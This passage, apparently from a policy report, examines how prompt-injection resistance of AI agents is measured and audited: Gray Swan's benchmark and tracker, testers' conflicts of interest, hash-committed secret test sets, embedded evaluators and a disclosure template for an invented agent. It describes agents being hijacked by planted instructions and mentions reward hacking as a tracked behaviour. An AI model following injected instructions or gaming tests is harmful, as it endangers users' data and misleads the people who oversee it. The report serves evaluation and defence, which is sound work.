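The benchmark version is the only difference both companies document. Suppose OpenAI's set contained all 1,130 of Anthropic's attacks plus 680 new ones, Sol behaved the same on the old ones, and the number of scenarios grew in proportion. Attacks in the new scenarios would then need to succeed about 39% of the time to raise the average from 20.0% to 27.0%. That rate is nearly double the old one, but it is quite possible because attackers had learned from the earlier round. Some of the seven-point difference may also be chance, since an average over only 28 scenarios could move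 that much if Gray Swan had picked another 28 of the same kind.

The configuration is harder to determine. Anthropic tested Claude without added safeguards and other companies' models through their public endpoints, which "may or may not include additional safeguards". If OpenAI's endpoint filtered some injections in July and OpenAI's own September test of Sol ran without the filter, Sol would look worse in September even on identical attacks. Sol may also have changed, since OpenAI updated it in August. OpenAI could publish Sol's rate on the original 1,130 attacks and list the safeguards it used. A result near 20% would suggest that the new attacks explain the difference, and a result near 27% would suggest that the configuration or the model version does.

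Results for a second model in both tests would also help. Press accounts of OpenAI's chart put Claude Opus 5 at 4.8%, compared with 2.0% in Anthropic's card. OpenAI's written account gives figures only for Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so it does not confirm this. If the 4.8% is right, two models from different companies both did worse on the larger set, which would support harder attacks as the explanation. The figure is too uncertain to base a purchase on until OpenAI or Gray Swan states it.

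Any filter on a competitor's endpoint would have lowered that competitor's rate, while Claude was tested without one. Anthropic's lead over Sol and Meta's Muse Spark (the best model from another company, at 16.5%) may therefore be larger than the card suggests, at least when comparing the models alone.

Even with these uncertainties, the shared benchmark is useful to buyers because it sometimes ranks models differently from the internal tests. On OpenAI's test with GPT-Red, Sol was the least resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models to indirect attacks and Luna the most resistant. On Gray Swan's attacks, where a lower percentage means more resistance, the order is reversed, with 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

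The ranking of Anthropic's models also depends on the test. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded about thirty times as often against Claude Mythos 5 as against Claude Sonnet 5. In Gray Swan's benchmark, Mythos 5 had the lower attack success rate, at 2.6% against 5.9% for Sonnet 5. Both results can be correct, because Gray Swan's scenarios cover coding, computer use and tool use but do not treat browsing as a separate category. The most relevant test for a firm is the one that matches how its own agent is used.

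### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

A developer decides which benchmarks go into its system card and can leave out one on which its model did badly. Gray Swan decides which benchmarks to report in its Frontier Hazard Tracker for the models it tests.

The tracker has 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica, they include prompt injection, reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), dark patterns (manipulative design), excessive token use and ideological bias. Gray Swan also tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and found that they weaken under sustained pressure. Rankings differ by measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, while Google's two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates for prompt injection.

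The rate of successful injection within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for the best model to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. To reach 94.3% within 15 attacks, single attacks must succeed roughly 15% of the time or more on average. The minimum is around 6% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a 64.7% rate, so an attacker would need little persistence against either model.

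Part of the gap between open and closed models may come from how people run them. A company that hosts an open model gets no protection from the developer's servers, while a closed model's endpoint may have filters that a tester cannot switch off. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the closed models Gray Swan tested had such filters. The rate measured without safeguards is still the right one for a buyer who plans to host an open model without adding any. Kolter also argues that such a buyer needs to know what the model does by default.

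Models can be ranked only if they were tested on the same version of the tracker, and only when the gap between them is larger than a couple of successful attacks could produce. Gray Swan keeps replacing the attacks, and Sol's rate rose seven points when the set grew from 1,130 to 1,810 attacks. Kolter says attackers have become more sophisticated and now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. Argon's 2.3% in December therefore doesn't show that it is less resistant than Opus 5, for which Anthropic reported 2.0% in July.

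Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and has the final word on the findings. Both statements come from the company, and no outside body has published an audit of them. There is some evidence in their favour, because Nvidia developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Gray Swan and its model still came last in the published injection results. (Fakti.bg counts the 12 among the tracker's 17, while UA.News treats them as separate.)

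### How independent is Gray Swan?

Gray Swan hosted the competition reported in March, built the benchmark and wrote the paper, but the companies whose models were tested were also involved in the work. Anthropic proposed the competition and made suggestions on its design and the paper. Meta helped develop scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. The two government institutes gave feedback on the scoring, scenarios and paper.

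Anthropic proposed the competition and also had the model with the lowest rate. Favouritism is unlikely to explain this, because the attacks came from hundreds of paid strangers who had good reason to break Claude. Meta had also helped with the scenarios, but its injection-resistant model, SecAlign 70B, did worse than the Claude and GPT models. By December, Google's models were ahead of Anthropic's in both Gray Swan's tracker and PromptArmor's separate test. A subtler influence is still possible, since a developer that helps to choose scenarios knows what kind of test is coming.

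Gray Swan's financial interests are the more lasting concern. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as users of Gray Swan's security services, and reports that the company has raised $40 million from investors at a valuation of $200 million. Gray Swan therefore has a reason not to embarrass its best customers. It also has a reason to make agents in general look vulnerable, because it sells protection for them, and Dziemian's post on the competition ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. These two interests push the published rates in opposite directions, so they don't give readers grounds to adjust the rates up or down.

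Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. That connection should be disclosed alongside any ranking that includes OpenAI's models. The injection results show no sign of favouritism towards OpenAI, since its models did worse than Anthropic's in the March competition and in Anthropic's July card.

Forbes reports that Gray Swan uses the attacks from its competitions to train two products. Shade is the attacker in Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests, and Cygnal monitors a model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful ones. Good results against Shade and on the benchmark are therefore not independent confirmations, because both draw on the same participants' ideas. If a company protected its agent with Cygnal and then reported a low attack success rate on the benchmark, Gray Swan would have supplied both the defence and the test.

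The data-sharing terms create the most important measurement problem. Developers receive the attacks on their own models and on open models so that they can train defences, which makes users' agents harder to hijack. But a developer that trains on one quarter's attacks will tend to do better on the next quarter's, to the extent that attackers in the competition reuse their techniques. Part of that improvement may not extend to attackers who have never entered a competition. Developers outside the arrangement don't receive the attacks, which could widen the gap between them and the developers who do.

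Gray Swan withholds part of the data, including attacks on other companies' closed models, and plans new scenarios every quarter. These precautions make the test hard to memorise, but a developer could still learn the style of a fairly small community, in which four people supplied all the attacks in four of the five most widely transferable families. In describing the benchmark results in their cards, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says whether it had received any of the attacks beforehand or trained on attacks from earlier rounds.

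### Gray Swan's answers to the six questions

1. **Which attacks, and can anyone see them?** The 95 attacks on Qwen are public, along with a small sample and the scenarios from the March competition. The rest are private, but two government institutes hold the full competition data, which is more outside access than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google gives to its internal injection tests.

2. **Did the attacker adapt?** In the competitions, yes: people revised their attacks against live models. In the benchmark, no: a model released after the competition faces attacks that nobody adjusted to it.

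3. **What is the unit?** The competition's 0.5% to 8.5% is per attempt and requires concealment. The benchmark and the tracker's injection results use success within a stated number of attempts. The cards leave out the number of successful attacks in each scenario, which readers need in order to judge small differences. They also do not state whether the newer benchmark still requires concealment.

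4. **Which configuration?** This is the weakest answer. In the competition Gray Swan asked vendors to turn their filters off. In Anthropic's July comparison Claude had no added safeguards and the others may have had some, while in OpenAI's September comparison Astra had safeguards and Sol's setup is unknown.

5. **What did the defence cost?** The benchmark measures only attacks, and nothing in the published injection results shows how many ordinary tasks the agents finished.

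6. **Who ran the test?** Gray Swan ran the competition and runs the tracker, with its own money by its own account. Developers published the benchmark results in their system cards, and they chose which models and settings to include. In every case the tester earns its living partly from the companies it ranks.

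## How independent evaluation of agent defences could be organised

Gray Swan sells security services to companies whose models it ranks. Other evaluators also depend on developers for money, data or permission. Outsiders can evaluate an agent's defences under five main arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Who pays | Who may publish | What limits training to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
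| Review of public documents | Whatever developers and researchers have published | The reviewer | The reviewer | Nothing, and a developer can raise its score by writing better documents |
| Testing of the released product | How the agent behaves for a customer | The tester, or a bounty | The tester, if the terms of service allow it | New attacks and no warning |
| Commissioned testing | Whatever the contract covers | The developer | Depends on the contract | The tester withholds the scenarios |
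| Shared benchmark with restricted data | Results of the same attacks on many models | The organiser, sponsors or clients | The organiser and the developers | New rounds and withheld attacks |
| Government body or evaluator inside the company | Possibly the attack set, logs and training data | Taxpayers, donors or the developer | Depends on the agreement | The evaluator can search the training data |

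Evaluators often have to accept limits on publication in return for access. A tester with an ordinary account can publish without showing the developer a draft, but can't see why an attack failed. An evaluator inside the company may be able to find out, but works under an agreement that may restrict what they can publish.

A developer that commissions tests can also choose which results to publish. The outside test of Claude Code's auto mode used 72 scenarios. A product that fails in 3% of scenarios would have an 11% chance of passing all 72. If its developer commissioned five such tests, the chance of at least one perfect result would be about 45%. There is no sign that Anthropic selected results this way. Developers could rule out such selection by announcing each test before it starts, so that outsiders would notice a missing report.

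### What a review of public documents can establish

Document review is cheap and needs nobody's permission. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 agents this way. They found public evidence for only 17% of the credits they had awarded for defences. They call the project independent and vendor-neutral, but all three are from Adversa AI, a security company that says it launched the quadrant. The other contributors include people from Cisco, CrowdStrike and the US standards agency NIST.

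Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes a scoring system that gives each agent 0 to 3 points for each of five kinds of defence: filtering inputs, isolating the agent, controlling its actions, filtering outputs, and monitoring. The strength of the evidence limits the score. A defence can get three points only if it is publicly verifiable through published security research, inspectable code or, as supporting evidence, a compliance certificate. A developer that claims advanced input filtering but publishes neither injection resistance rates nor code can get at most one point for it.

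"Verified" here means supported by evidence from public sources rather than confidential vendor documents, as the project lead, Eugene Neelou, told Help Net Security in *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*. Nobody attacked the 100 agents for the project, despite the title of SecurityWeek's *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked*. A verified defence may still not work, because a published vulnerability that shows how to bypass a control also counts as public evidence about it. The remaining 83% of credits may also belong to defences that work well. Certificates are weak evidence too. Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a company's certificates and its agents' technical defences, apart from monitoring.

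An automated chain of AI systems collected the documents, wrote the profiles and calculated the scores. People reviewed the results it flagged and approved the final list. Adversa AI has low confidence in the scores for input filtering, the defence most relevant to injection, because they often rest on inference or on vendors' claims. Neelou and colleagues state that no agent in the group has an injection classifier on by default. That is hard to reconcile with Google's description of Gemini's defences, or with Anthropic's statement that Cowork's probes are always on, unless those products were not in the group.

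The overall score is easy to misuse. With A for how exposed the agent is to attack, B for the damage a hijacked agent could do and D for its total defence points, the formula is

score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

When D is 7, the score equals B, the agent's potential for damage. An agent with a B of 8 out of 10 then scores 8, which falls in the "minimal risk" band. An equally well-defended agent with a B of 3 scores 3, or "high risk". Adversa AI designed the score to reward capability that comes with adequate defences, but a firm that used it as a measure of safety would choose the more dangerous agent.

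Document review is better at establishing what an agent can do. Help Net Security reports that 98% of the agents combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. This shows a firm that an injection could steal its data, but not how often one would succeed.

### Testing the product that customers use

A tester with an ordinary account gets the same agent that customers use, including any safeguards on the developer's servers. The tester can also run the test without telling the developer, so that the developer cannot prepare for it.

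The main obstacle is legal. A researcher who plants an instruction in their own mailbox attacks only their own data, but the agent runs on the developer's computers, under the developer's terms of service. If those terms forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, the developer can close the account or sue for breach of contract. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law, but that policy does not bind companies.

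Developers could offer a safe harbour, a public promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow stated rules. The rules might require researchers to attack only their own accounts and to report serious flaws before publishing. The promise would have to cover publication as well as testing, because buyers learn nothing from results that researchers must keep private.

Makers of security software have used contracts to control testing before. According to TechTarget, the testing company NSS Labs complained that many vendors, including CrowdStrike, had licences that barred customers from testing products without permission. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs in 2016 to test its Falcon software privately, then ended the arrangement because it doubted the quality of the work. NSS Labs bought Falcon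 through a reseller and tested it anyway for a public comparison.

In February 2017, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to stop the testing firm NSS Labs from publishing results for CrowdStrike's Falcon security software, and lost, according to The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017). NSS Labs published a poor grade for Falcon. Two years later it retracted the result, admitting that the test was incomplete and that it had not switched on Falcon's prevention features. The retraction was part of a confidential settlement, so it carries less weight than a neutral expert's finding would. The case still supports testers' concern that a vendor with a veto could keep bad results from its customers, and vendors' concern that a tester who never checks the configuration with them can publish wrong results. Testing an agent with its confirmation prompts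 switched off would repeat NSS Labs' mistake.

Bug bounties avoid the legal problem because the developer invites the attacks and pays for those that work. But they don't measure an attack success rate, since nobody counts private failed attempts, and the developer usually decides which findings qualify and when researchers may publish them. A standing public prize could provide evidence of how hard it is to develop an attack. If a developer offered $50,000 to anyone who made its agent forward a particular file, and nobody claimed the money for six months, an attack would probably be difficult or expensive to develop. That conclusion would hold only if skilled people knew of the prize, thought it worth their time, and didn't expect to earn more by using the attack criminally.

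The product can also change between the test and the report. The testing lab MRG Effitas began a comparison of eight security products on 26 May 2026 and published it on 24 August, 90 days later, according to AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026). Between those dates, Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. A report on Opus 4.8 that followed the same schedule would have appeared a month after Opus 5.

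Faster publication helps only partly, because a researcher who reports a serious flaw before publication gives the developer time to fix it. The researcher can repeat some of the attacks on the day of publication and report both sets of results with their dates. If an attack worked in May and fails in August, buyers learn that the earlier version was vulnerable and that the developer has probably fixed that weakness.

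### The antivirus industry's testing protocol

Antivirus vendors and testers argued for years about samples, money and advance notice of tests. A research director at McAfee told eWeek that the choice of malware samples probably caused more problems than almost anything else in testing. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testing labs, wrote a protocol to settle such disputes. The table gives the main rules from AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019). AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) shows that version 1.3 was current by January 2026.

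| Dispute | AMTSO's rule in 2019 | In a test of injection resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The tester announces its plan at least five working days ahead | The developer could tighten its safeguards in that time |
| Refusal | A vendor may ask to stay out, but the tester can include it anyway | The same rule would work |
| Special versions | A participating vendor discloses how the tested product differs from the one customers get | The rule should also cover special treatment of test accounts |
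| Changes during a test | Vendors may not make changes intended to affect the result, but may issue ordinary updates | Outsiders can't see changes on the developer's servers |
| Samples | The tester explains their origin and gives vendors evidence to check the verdicts | The evidence may help a developer block similar attacks |
| Earlier access | The tester discloses whether some vendors could have seen the samples | The rule would cover attacks that Gray Swan shares with developers |
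| Money | The report names the source of funding and the tester's other services | The same rule would work |

Vendors that agree to make disclosures become participants, which gives them the right to check how the tester configured their product and to publish comments on the result. If NSS Labs had let CrowdStrike check the configuration in 2017, CrowdStrike might have found the fault before publication. The tester can still test a product if its vendor declines to participate. Only two of the eight vendors in the MRG Effitas test were participants, and the lab tested the other six anyway, including Microsoft. Similar rules would let a lab test an agent without its developer's consent and still give the developer a fair chance to correct mistakes.

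AMTSO checks whether a tester followed the protocol but does not vouch for the accuracy of the results. If a tester never publishes a test, AMTSO removes the announcement and the plan from its website, which makes it harder to notice that a result is missing. A register of agent tests should keep the announcements and plans for unpublished tests.

Funding can compromise a tester's independence even when it is disclosed. The testing lab AV-Comparatives lets vendors enter its public tests for free. It receives money from the European Union, the regional government of Tyrol and the University of Innsbruck, but it also carries out commissioned tests and sells vendors consultancy and logo licences. The public money makes the lab less dependent on vendors, but vendors are still its customers.

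The protocol also led to a lawsuit in September 2018, when NSS Labs sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, claiming that vendors were using it to boycott testers who did not follow it. A federal court in California dismissed the claims, largely because the standard was voluntary, but allowed NSS Labs to amend them. NSS Labs dropped the case in December 2019 (NSS Labs, 2019). Schwabe, the law firm that defended AMTSO, acknowledges that vendors outnumber testers among AMTSO's members. The court did not consider this majority coercive under antitrust law, but it could still produce rules that suit vendors. A similar body for AI agents should therefore give testers and customers enough votes to block a rule that only developers want.

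The comparison with antivirus testing is less useful for the attacks themselves. A malware tester can run a file on an unprotected computer and confirm that it does damage. The effect of an injection depends on the agent, so the same email may hijack one and leave another unaffected. Agents also vary between runs, so the tester has to repeat each attack. Real samples are scarcer too. Neelou and colleagues find that confirmed incidents involving agents mostly come from compromised software packages and connectors, while attacks in which an injection leads to a harmful action come largely from laboratories. Testers therefore have to write many of the attacks themselves, and readers have to trust that they chose them fairly.

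### How a secret test set can be trusted

Testers have to keep their attacks secret so that developers can't train on them, but readers need some assurance that the testers didn't change the set of attacks after seeing the results. A cryptographic hash, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, can provide this assurance. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file that gives that string.

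The tester publishes the hash before the test and the file afterwards. Anyone can then hash the file and confirm that the result matches the published hash. Someone might guess the contents of a short file and check the guess against the hash, so the tester adds a long random number to each file before hashing it.

A test of one agent could work like this:

1. The tester writes 1,000 scenarios, each with a user's task, a planted instruction and a rule for what counts as success. It publishes a separate hash for each scenario in a dated public register. It also publishes the test plan, including the number of attempts and a promise to report the result whatever it is.

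2. A third party, such as a university or a government institute, takes custody of the files. It confirms that they match the hashes and that the agent can carry out the harmful tasks when a user asks for them directly.

3. The tester records the product's version and settings. The developer confirms in writing that test accounts get the same product as customers.

4. A public lottery draw on a date fixed in the plan supplies a number that neither side controls. A published program uses the number to select 200 of the 1,000 scenarios.

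5. The tester makes 15 attempts at each selected scenario from ordinary accounts, and the custodian keeps the logs. Suppose that at least one attempt succeeds in 16 scenarios. The success rate within 15 attempts is then 8%, with a margin of about four percentage points either way.

6. The developer sees the evidence for the 16 successes and has two weeks to dispute them. The custodian rules on each objection and publishes the number of verdicts it changed.

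7. The tester publishes the report. A second lottery draw selects 50 of the 200 scenarios for immediate release, together with their random numbers, so that anyone can check the hashes and judge the quality of the attacks. The other 150 follow six months later, and the unused 800 stay secret for later rounds.

Random selection in the last step prevents the tester from releasing only its best scenarios. If ten of the 200 scenarios were faulty, a random release of 50 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Delaying the release of the other 150 gives the developer time to fix weaknesses before criminals can read about them.

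The hashes prove that the tester fixed the scenarios in advance, but they are no evidence that the attacks are strong or varied, or that the developer never saw them. A dishonest tester could also commit to several sets of scenarios and report only the one that gave the result it wanted, so the register has to keep every announcement.

Even if the tester holds the attacks beforehand, the developer can see them once the test begins, because every attack passes through its servers. The developer could promise not to store the test traffic or train on it, but the tester could not confirm this from outside. Using each scenario only once is safer, and the pool of 1,000 would last five rounds. The tester could also run the previous model on the new scenarios, to check whether a change in results came from the model or from the difficulty of the scenarios.

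An adaptive attacker creates its attacks during the test, so the tester can't commit to them beforehand. The tester can instead fix the scenarios, the attack program and its budget in advance, then publish a hash of the complete log as soon as the test ends. If the attackers are human, the tester can fix the rules, the payment and the number of hours.

*AgentShield Benchmark*, which compares products that detect attacks on agents, offers a version of this procedure for vendors that won't hand over their software. The vendor publishes a hash of its model, the organiser reveals a random number that selects the test cases, and the vendor runs them on its own computer and returns signed results. AgentGuard, the product marked as using this procedure, has the top score, 98.4.

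Random selection stops a vendor from choosing the cases that favour it, but the vendor could still prepare for all 537 if it can read them beforehand. Signatures show who submitted the results and whether anyone altered them later. They cannot prove on their own that the model behind the published hash produced those results, so a run by an outside evaluator would still be more convincing.

### Evaluators with inside access

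An evaluator inside the company could answer questions that product testing can't settle. These include whether the attacks in a published test also appeared in the training data, how many runs the developer left out, and how often its classifier flags harmless pages.

Government bodies can do some of this work without depending on developers for fees. CAISI named the model in its report on agent hijacking and released its improvements to AgentDojo for others to use. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute could also use the full competition data they hold to check Gray Swan's published figures.

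In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed a voluntary White House accord on working with external auditors or evaluators.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove material in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, but METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it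 agrees with the reason.

Other evaluators have less access. Those at the middle of Anthropic's three levels may publish without approval, but those at the lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission. If an evaluator at the lowest level publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing of interest or Anthropic withheld permission.

Anthropic also writes that evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Its first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, a standard Accenture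 would not meet.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord, which is a weaker commitment than Altman's promise.

Inside access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whatever the reason, colleagues who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less.

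These arrangements could cover prompt-injection claims, but they were designed mainly for other risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release miss dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this and is now one of OpenAI's four assessors, so it has an interest in the argument, though the point is reasonable. METR's reports will cover Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, which is broad enough to include prompt injection, but six people would have to examine it alongside everything else. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that a team of that size cannot audit a frontier laboratory and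 will spend most of its capacity just keeping up.

Checking a single injection claim is a much smaller job. An evaluator with the attack set, the logs and the product settings could recalculate the published rate and rerun a random sample of attacks. With access to the training data, it could also report how many of the attacks, or close copies of them, were in that data. None of this would require publishing the attacks.

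### Audit laws

State law could require some outside scrutiny. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. Neither measure would necessarily lead anyone to check a developer's claims about prompt-injection resistance.

If auditors check only whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, a developer whose framework omits prompt injection could pass without anyone examining its attack success rates. Google's framework tests for Gemini 3, for example, omitted prompt injection. Auditors would examine those rates if the law or the developer's framework required the developer to back up its published security claims with evidence.

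A registry would help customers find out who audits AI systems, but being listed would not give an auditor access to a developer's attack set or show that the auditor can write an effective prompt injection.

An annual audit that tested only the current model could also miss several others, since Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were published 57 days apart. An annual audit would be more useful for checking the records behind all the rates a developer had published that year, if the developer had kept the logs.

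## What developers would need to disclose

An auditor needs to know what a developer measured, and how, to check its prompt-injection rates. Most companies that sell agents don't publish enough for an auditor to begin.

### What companies publish now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of current practice. It documents 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates, as of 31 December 2025. Each agent had to be general-purpose, available to anyone and able to work with little supervision. It also had to attract a lot of public interest or come from a major developer. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five are browser agents, and 13 are platforms for automating business work.

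The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, from its price to its third-party testing. Seven of them each coded certain fields across all 30 agents, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They used only public information and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Eight of the 45 fields cover safety and evaluation, which makes 240 entries, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only seven of the consumer agents had documented defences against prompt injection. Four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two.)

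Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, had some of the largest gaps in disclosure. It works with almost no supervision once the user gives it a task, and in 2025 security researchers found several prompt-injection vulnerabilities in it. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

The Index describes agents rather than the models inside them, so if a company builds an agent on a GPT model and publishes no tests, the entry stays blank even when OpenAI has tested the model. This rule is right for injection claims because an agent's tools and instructions change how often attacks succeed. But a completed entry can still leave out a lot. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, yet Anthropic's 2026 system cards give no false-positive rate for the safeguards that protect it.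 The Index also predates those cards, so it doesn't reflect this year's improvements.

### A minimum report

The six questions from the first section can be turned into ten items that a developer could report for every agent.

| Item | What to report | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Number of scenarios and of distinct techniques, and who wrote them | Thousands of attacks means thousands of different attacks |
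| Training overlap | Test attacks, or near copies, in the training data, and whether the test attacker also supplied training data | A model that has learned one attacker's habits will resist other attackers |
| Attacker | People or program, knowledge of the defence, feedback, number of attempts, and success against the undefended model | A low rate proves a strong defence, even if the attacker was weak |
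| Rates | Successes per attempt and within k attempts, the rule for a success, and 95% intervals | A 1% rate per attempt means that 1% of persistent attackers succeed |
| Surfaces | Separate counts for browser, coding, email and so on | A good browser result also applies to coding |
| Configuration and date | Version, system prompt, tools, safeguards and test dates | Every customer gets the protection that the developer tested |
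| Classifier | Recall and false-positive rate at the threshold customers get | A classifier that catches most attacks rarely blocks harmless content |
| Ordinary tasks | Tasks finished with and without safeguards | The extra resistance cost nothing |
| Evaluator | Who ran the test, who paid, and what else the tester sells to the developer | A test the developer controlled was independent |
| Changes | The previous version's result on the same test, and final scores on retired tests | A better score on a different test means a better product |

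Developers would need to disclose exactly how they decide whether an attack succeeded. *INFUSE* reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the record of each run, and 15.4% when automatic checks examined what had changed on the computer. A company that switched from the first method to the second could report a success rate about a fifth lower without changing its agent.

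The developer should calculate confidence intervals using the number of scenarios as the sample size, not the number of attempts. It could also publish which attempt first succeeded in each scenario. Readers could then calculate the success rate within any number of attempts up to the test's limit. Publishing this would not reveal the wording of the attacks.

The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, can affect resistance to prompt injection more than a safety classifier does. *INFUSE* tested both defenses on attacks selected because they often worked. Adding protective instructions to the system prompt cut the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while using external safety classifiers instead cut it only to about 44%. A customer who replaces the developer's system prompt with their own could therefore lose most of the protection without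 noticing.

Developers would need to report recall and the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully publish the recall from a loose threshold beside the false-positive rate from a strict one, even though no customer would get both.

### The report for an invented agent

Courier is a hypothetical agent that answers email and searches the web and shared files. Its developer advertises it with one sentence: "Courier resists more than 99% of prompt-injection attacks." The full report behind that sentence might look like this.

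| Item | Courier 2.3 (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Attacks | 240 scenarios using 24 techniques; an outside firm wrote 150 and the company's staff wrote 90 |
| Training overlap | Near copies of 12 scenarios were in the training data, and no attack succeeded in those 12; without them, attacks succeeded in 18 of 228 scenarios (7.9%). The attacker supplied no training data |
| Attacker | A program that sees Courier's replies but not the classifier's scores, with 15 attempts per scenario; with safeguards off, it succeeded in 96 of 240 scenarios (40%) |
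| Rates | 32 of 3,600 attempts (0.9%); 3 scenarios on the first attempt, 11 within 5 attempts and 18 within 15 (7.5%, interval 4.8–11.5%). A success means that the harmful action took place |
| Surfaces, within 15 attempts | Email 6 of 120 scenarios, web pages 4 of 80, shared files 8 of 40 |
| Configuration and date | Standard system prompt and tools, classifier on, user confirmation for payments; tested 2–13 March. API customers get no safeguards |
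| Classifier | Caught 704 of 800 injections (88%); flagged 36 of 12,000 harmless emails (0.3%) and 45 of 3,000 harmless files (1.5%) |
| Ordinary tasks | Finished 431 of 500 with safeguards and 445 without |
| Evaluator | The company ran the test; the outside firm reran 50 scenarios and agreed on 48. The company paid the firm, which sells it nothing else |
| Changes | Attacks on version 2.2 succeeded in 31 of the same 240 scenarios. The company retired a test of 500 known attacks, all of which version 2.3 resisted |

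The advertisement is true, since 99.1% of attempts failed. But the attacker succeeded in one in 13 scenarios, and in one in five of those where the attack arrived in a shared file. With only 40 file scenarios, the true rate for files could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, though even 11% is well above the 5% measured for email. A firm could reasonably connect Courier to its mailboxes now and keep it away from the shared drive until the next version. It could also estimate how many harmless emails the classifier will wrongly flag, which is about six a week if its staff receive 2,000.

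A customer building on Courier through the API would use the 40% figure instead and probably want to add safeguards before letting the agent read anything from strangers.

### What can stay private

Courier's maker could publish that whole table without including the text of any attack. The report consists of counts, dates and descriptions, so an attacker who read it would still have to write a working injection.

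Published counts could be wrong, so a trusted evaluator needs more information than the developer publishes. The developer should give the evaluator the classifier's scores and any attacks that still work, along with the attack set, logs and training data discussed in the previous section. It should also share the working attacks privately with any other company whose agent they can hijack.

Developers can keep some information private. Nobody needs the classifier's internal parameters to judge its error rates, and customers' emails should not leave the company just because the developer used them to measure false positives. The developer can also keep the exact threshold secret if it publishes the error rates at that threshold.

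According to AGORA's copy of California's law on advanced AI models, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The developer must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. If prompt-injection reports followed the same rule, a reader could tell whether a missing rate had been withheld or never measured.

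### Objections to disclosure

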